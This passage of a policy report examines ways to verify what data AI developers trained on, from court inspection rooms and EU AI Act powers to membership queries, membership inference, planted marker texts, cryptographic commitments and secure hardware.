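A posted summary also lets a regulator or a court hold the developer to its answers. If a former employee or a leaked document later shows that an answer was false, the developer has broken a legal duty. Without a summary, there would be no false statement to act on. A summary helps in this way only when its answers are specific. OpenAI's statement that its main sources include "community and general-interest sites," for example, would be very hard to disprove.

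Summaries could do somewhat more to address bias without exposing any documents. The Commission hopes that businesses building on a model will use them to judge how diverse its data is. If a summary listed the approximate amount of text in each language, a business with Roma customers could see whether Romani was scarce and, if so, test the model in Romani before relying on it. In answer to the question about languages, OpenAI promises "substantial representation across EU official languages" but gives no amounts. Romani is not an official EU language, so this business would learn only that the corpus also contains some other languages "from around the world".

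## Inspection without publication

A developer can let outsiders check its training data without publishing it. It could let a few inspectors examine the data, answer questions about particular documents, or prove that it trained the model on the data it describes. Inspection has gone furthest in lawsuits, because US law lets each side demand relevant evidence from the other before trial.

### Lawyers in a locked room

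According to Futurism, OpenAI first let outsiders view its training data under an agreement with authors who were suing it, including Sarah Silverman and Paul Tremblay. Their representatives had to work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge adopted the agreed rules, which included the use of a computer with no internet connection.

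The New York Times, the Daily News and several other newspapers agreed similar terms in October 2024. The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) sets out the conditions:

- OpenAI provides a secured laptop, linked to the computer that holds the data, along with search tools. Inspectors can request other software a week ahead, but OpenAI has to approve it.
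- Inspectors give five days' notice, show government identification and sign a log. They may not bring phones or cameras, and OpenAI may watch them from outside the room.
- They may write down statistics, such as the number of matches, but may not copy training text into their notes.
- To take an extract away, they save it in a special folder. OpenAI then has seven business days to hand it over or object.
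- Only lawyers and other approved people may see the data or the notes.

Anthropic offered authors a similar secure room in 2025, under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) in the *Bartz* case.

Under these rules, an auditor could measure bias by counting the documents in a random sample that mention Roma people and writing down the total. But the total would stay secret unless OpenAI or the court lifted the restriction. The inspectors were also there to find their clients' work, not to measure bias. Someone harmed by a biased model would first need a legal claim strong enough to reach this stage.

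### What went wrong

In a joint letter to the judge in November 2024, the news publishers suing OpenAI and the company itself gave conflicting accounts of the first three weeks of the inspection. The publishers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room and were "nowhere near done". The publishers complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, and said OpenAI had refused to install some software and had shut down searches that were still running. OpenAI replied that the publishers' consultants had overloaded the system with badly formed searches and had asked for hundreds of irrelevant programs, including some that did not exist.

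The data came to several hundred terabytes of text, and the publishers were searching it for nearly 20 million works. They wanted OpenAI to state which of these works it had used to train each family of models. OpenAI objected that this amounted to almost 500 million separate requests.

On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) set aside for the inspection. Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024) reports that the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not the names and folders that linked each match to a place in the training data. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the publishers had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

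The cost of the inspection alone is unclear. Press Gazette reported at the time that The New York Times had spent at least $7.6 million on the whole case. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

Much of this work may have been unnecessary. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools" to search the training data efficiently. In a motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company had already run several searches for their articles, and that it handed over the results nine months after saying it could not do such searches. Much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, and OpenAI denies obstructing the case. The motion was still pending in mid-October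 2026. If the allegation is true, future inspectors should first ask the developer which searches it has already run.

### What the plaintiffs learned

The inspection did show the publishers that the data contained millions of their works, but they learned more from internal documents and testimony. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) reports their allegation that between 2019 and 2022 Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine. The publishers also allege that OpenAI's software stripped the copyright notices from over 99% of the articles in dispute.

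OpenAI describes its methods differently. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company says it used Common Crawl, filtered out the publishers' sites with a blocklist and did not bypass paywalls. The court had not yet decided whether the training was fair use when Hendrix reviewed the case in November (*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). Both sides' claims concern how OpenAI collected and processed the data, which an inspector might not be able to work out from the files.

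Inspectors also cannot examine data that no longer exists. OpenAI had deleted some pirated data, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered its in-house lawyers to share their messages about deleted datasets, Law360 reported. OpenAI challenged the order, and Judge Sidney Stein said in January that the messages might be privileged, but that it was "not a good look" for the company to have wavered, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

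A court can also order a developer to hand over a dataset. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes how the judge in the case brought by Tremblay and other authors made OpenAI produce the entire English Colang dataset. The judge kept the dataset's size and technical details secret and required a plan to protect it from hackers.

### What regulators and researchers can demand

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's technical documentation without a lawsuit, along with "any additional information" it needs to check compliance. For most general-purpose models, this documentation must cover where the data came from, how the developer filtered it, and any methods used to detect bias. The public summary covers much less. The Commission can fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers.

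Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. Neither article mentions access to the training corpus. The Commission could argue that a random sample counts as additional information, but a developer might challenge that in court.

The Act is more explicit about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications. Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the training data where they need it for their work. However, the company that sells such software may have built it on another company's foundation model. It could then hand over only its own data, and the authorities would still lack access to the pretraining corpus.

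Shen and colleagues conclude that regulators may need the dataset itself to check a developer's claims about personal information. But the Commission's known requests since August 2026 concern copyright policies and missing summaries, and there is no public sign that it has inspected a foundation model's training data.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for giving researchers access to internal data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for data that would help them study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The company has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that access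 would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

This would suit a study of bias much better than court inspection does, because the researchers choose the question and the public sees the answer. But the law does not cover foundation models as such, and the detailed rules on how researchers apply for data took effect only in October 2025. There is no public example of researchers using the law to examine a chatbot's pretraining corpus. Companies may also resist. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public.

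### Asking about one document at a time

A membership query is a much smaller form of access. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, proposed that developers publish a compact record of their corpus against which anyone could check a text. Their tool uses a Bloom filter, which works as follows:

1. Cut the corpus into short chunks of equal length.
2. Start with a long row of zeros. Use several mathematical functions to turn each chunk into several positions in the row, and change those positions to 1.
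3. To check a new chunk, calculate its positions. If any of them is still 0, the chunk was not among those recorded. If all are 1, it probably was.

False matches occur when other chunks happen to have filled the same positions. With *n* chunks, *m* positions and *k* functions, the rate of false matches is about

(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

With ten positions per chunk and seven functions, the chance of a false match on any one chunk is 0.8%. A long passage contains many chunks, so a false match on all of them is very unlikely. The record is about 3% of the size of the corpus, or roughly 0.8 terabytes for the Olmo 3 mix.

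Such a tool would let a novelist check whether a model had trained on a particular book, or a researcher check whether it had trained on test questions. Like other exact searches, it would miss rewordings. Nobody can read the corpus from the record, but a stranger could check whether the corpus contains a guessed sentence, such as one that gives someone's name and diagnosis. Shen and colleagues found no law that requires developers to answer membership queries.

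Because the auditor has to supply the documents, these queries cannot show whether a corpus is representative, but they can reveal some kinds of unequal treatment. Suppose an auditor finds 60% of a list of pages about Roma people in the corpus, but 90% of a comparable list about another minority. That would suggest the developer's filters removed a larger share of the pages about Roma people.

### Whether the data shown is the data used

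An inspector in a secure room normally has to take the developer's word that the model was trained on the files provided. A tester can try to check this from the model itself, using a method called membership inference. Training on a text usually makes a model better at predicting it, so the tester measures how well the model predicts a document and guesses that it was in the training data if the score is high enough.

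Membership inference, which tests whether a document was in a model's training data, works badly for large language models. Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a document from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) reports that most of the several methods tested on the Pythia models barely beat guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) evaluates a method that needs much more computation because it requires training many comparison models. The AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions, and many decisions about single documents were so sensitive to randomness in training that they were no better than a coin toss.

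If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 that wrongly flags 1% of the documents not used in training will catch only about 6% of those that were.

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents. Suppose documents used in training score higher than unused ones by a tenth of a standard deviation. One document's score would then be almost no evidence, but the averages of 1,000 used and 1,000 unused documents would typically differ by 2.2 standard errors. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues (2024) used this approach to distinguish the training and held-out parts of the Pile, with no false positives. However, they counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, and unused data would pass that threshold by chance up to one time in ten.

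The comparison is fair only if use in training is the sole difference between the two sets. A novelist could compare a published book with unpublished drafts, but a model might predict the polished text better even if it had trained on neither. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that testers therefore usually cannot know their rate of false accusations.

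Planted marker texts avoid this problem. A publisher could invent 1,000 similar nonsense sentences, choose one at random to put on its website, and keep the rest secret. A model that wasn't trained on the planted sentence would have a one in 1,000 chance of assigning the highest probability to that sentence.

It is difficult to get the model to memorize the marker. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues (2024) planted invented passages in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could detect long passages repeated 1,000 times, with an AUC of 0.75, but not shorter ones repeated 100 times. A developer that removes duplicates would delete most of the copies.

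*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler method, in which the owner of a text makes several rewordings, each with a different hidden statistical pattern, then publishes one and keeps the others private. The researchers compared how well a model predicted each version and detected four sets of test questions that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to words, which developers of closed models seldom reveal in full. It also does not work for text already online.

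### Proof from the developer

A developer that wants to be believed can offer much stronger evidence. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe "proof of training data", in which the developer gives a trusted verifier the data in the order it was used, the training code and the checkpoints. The developer must also commit to a random seed in a way that stops it from choosing a convenient starting point.

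The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data that supposedly came just before it, since a model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it than later. The verifier can also repeat a few short stretches of training, as outsiders could with Olmo 3's published checkpoints. In tests on models that are small by current standards, these checks detected every kind of forged record known from earlier research, but they could still miss a few hundred hidden documents.

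Cryptographic commitments would stop a developer from changing its account of the training data later. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash is left, which it publishes when training starts. If it later shows an auditor a document, it can prove that the document was in the committed corpus by supplying one hash for each round of pairing. For the 3.87 billion documents of the Olmo 3 mix, that means 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

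With a commitment, the auditor could also pick 100,000 position numbers at random and ask for those documents, and the developer could not swap in more flattering ones. But the developer could still commit to a clean corpus and train on a different one.

Cryptography can in principle close that gap too, by proving that a given corpus produced a given model while revealing neither. For large models, such proofs currently take far too long to generate. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024), proving a single training step took 15 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The largest Olmo 3 model has 3,200 times as many parameters and took many thousands of steps to train.

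Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a protected mode and sign a record of the code they ran. If that code also hashes the training data, the record links the data to the model. In 2025, however, the TEE.fail attack extracted the secret signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with such keys can forge the records. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer training in its own data centre has.

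### Whether anything is missing

Most of these methods test whether listed data was used. Showing that the developer left nothing off the list is much harder, because testers can only look for datasets they already suspect were used.

Computing records could expose a large omission from the disclosed training data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the Olmo team had secretly trained its largest model on another trillion tokens, it would have used about 18% more compute than its stated 5.5 trillion tokens required, but a few thousand extra documents would make no measurable difference.

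To rule out small omissions, the developer would have to account for every training step, from the random starting parameters to the released model. Even then, data can enter indirectly. If another model wrote some of the training text, that model's training data may have influenced the text, so the verifier would need the same proof for that model. Even an honest developer may be unable to list all of its training data. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that no complete system existed for recording where training data comes from.

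### What each option offers

| Option | What it can reveal | Who sees it | Main cost | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court inspection | Whether the plaintiffs' works are in the data | Lawyers and approved experts | Months of work and high legal fees | The developer, to show everything it used |
| Demand by the Commission | Documentation, and possibly data | Officials and appointed experts | Skilled staff | Officials to investigate, and the developer to answer fully |
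| Vetted researchers, if the law covered model developers | Measurements of bias | Researchers, then the public through their results | Vetting and secure computers | Researchers to protect the data, and the developer to show everything |
| Membership queries | Whether a known text is present | Anyone | An index and its upkeep | The developer, to index everything |
| Commitment with random samples | How common something is in the committed corpus | The auditor | Small | The developer, to train on the corpus it committed to |
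| Secure hardware | Whether a given corpus produced the model | Anyone who checks the signed record | Changes to the training system | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machines |

Inspection could work nearly as well as publication for measuring a known kind of bias. For example, a vetted team with a random sample and permission to publish its totals could have done most of Ceron and colleagues' work on political opinions without anyone else seeing the documents. A commitment would make the sample trustworthy with little extra effort. But no law clearly gives such a team access to a foundation model's corpus.

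Publication is better than inspection for finding faults that nobody planned to look for. The Stanford team could have scanned LAION-5B in a secure room, but it began the scan only after a tip from someone who had seen the public dataset. Published data also lets a second team check the first team's work. A regulator that relied on inspection would need to let several teams in and give the public a way to suggest what to look for.
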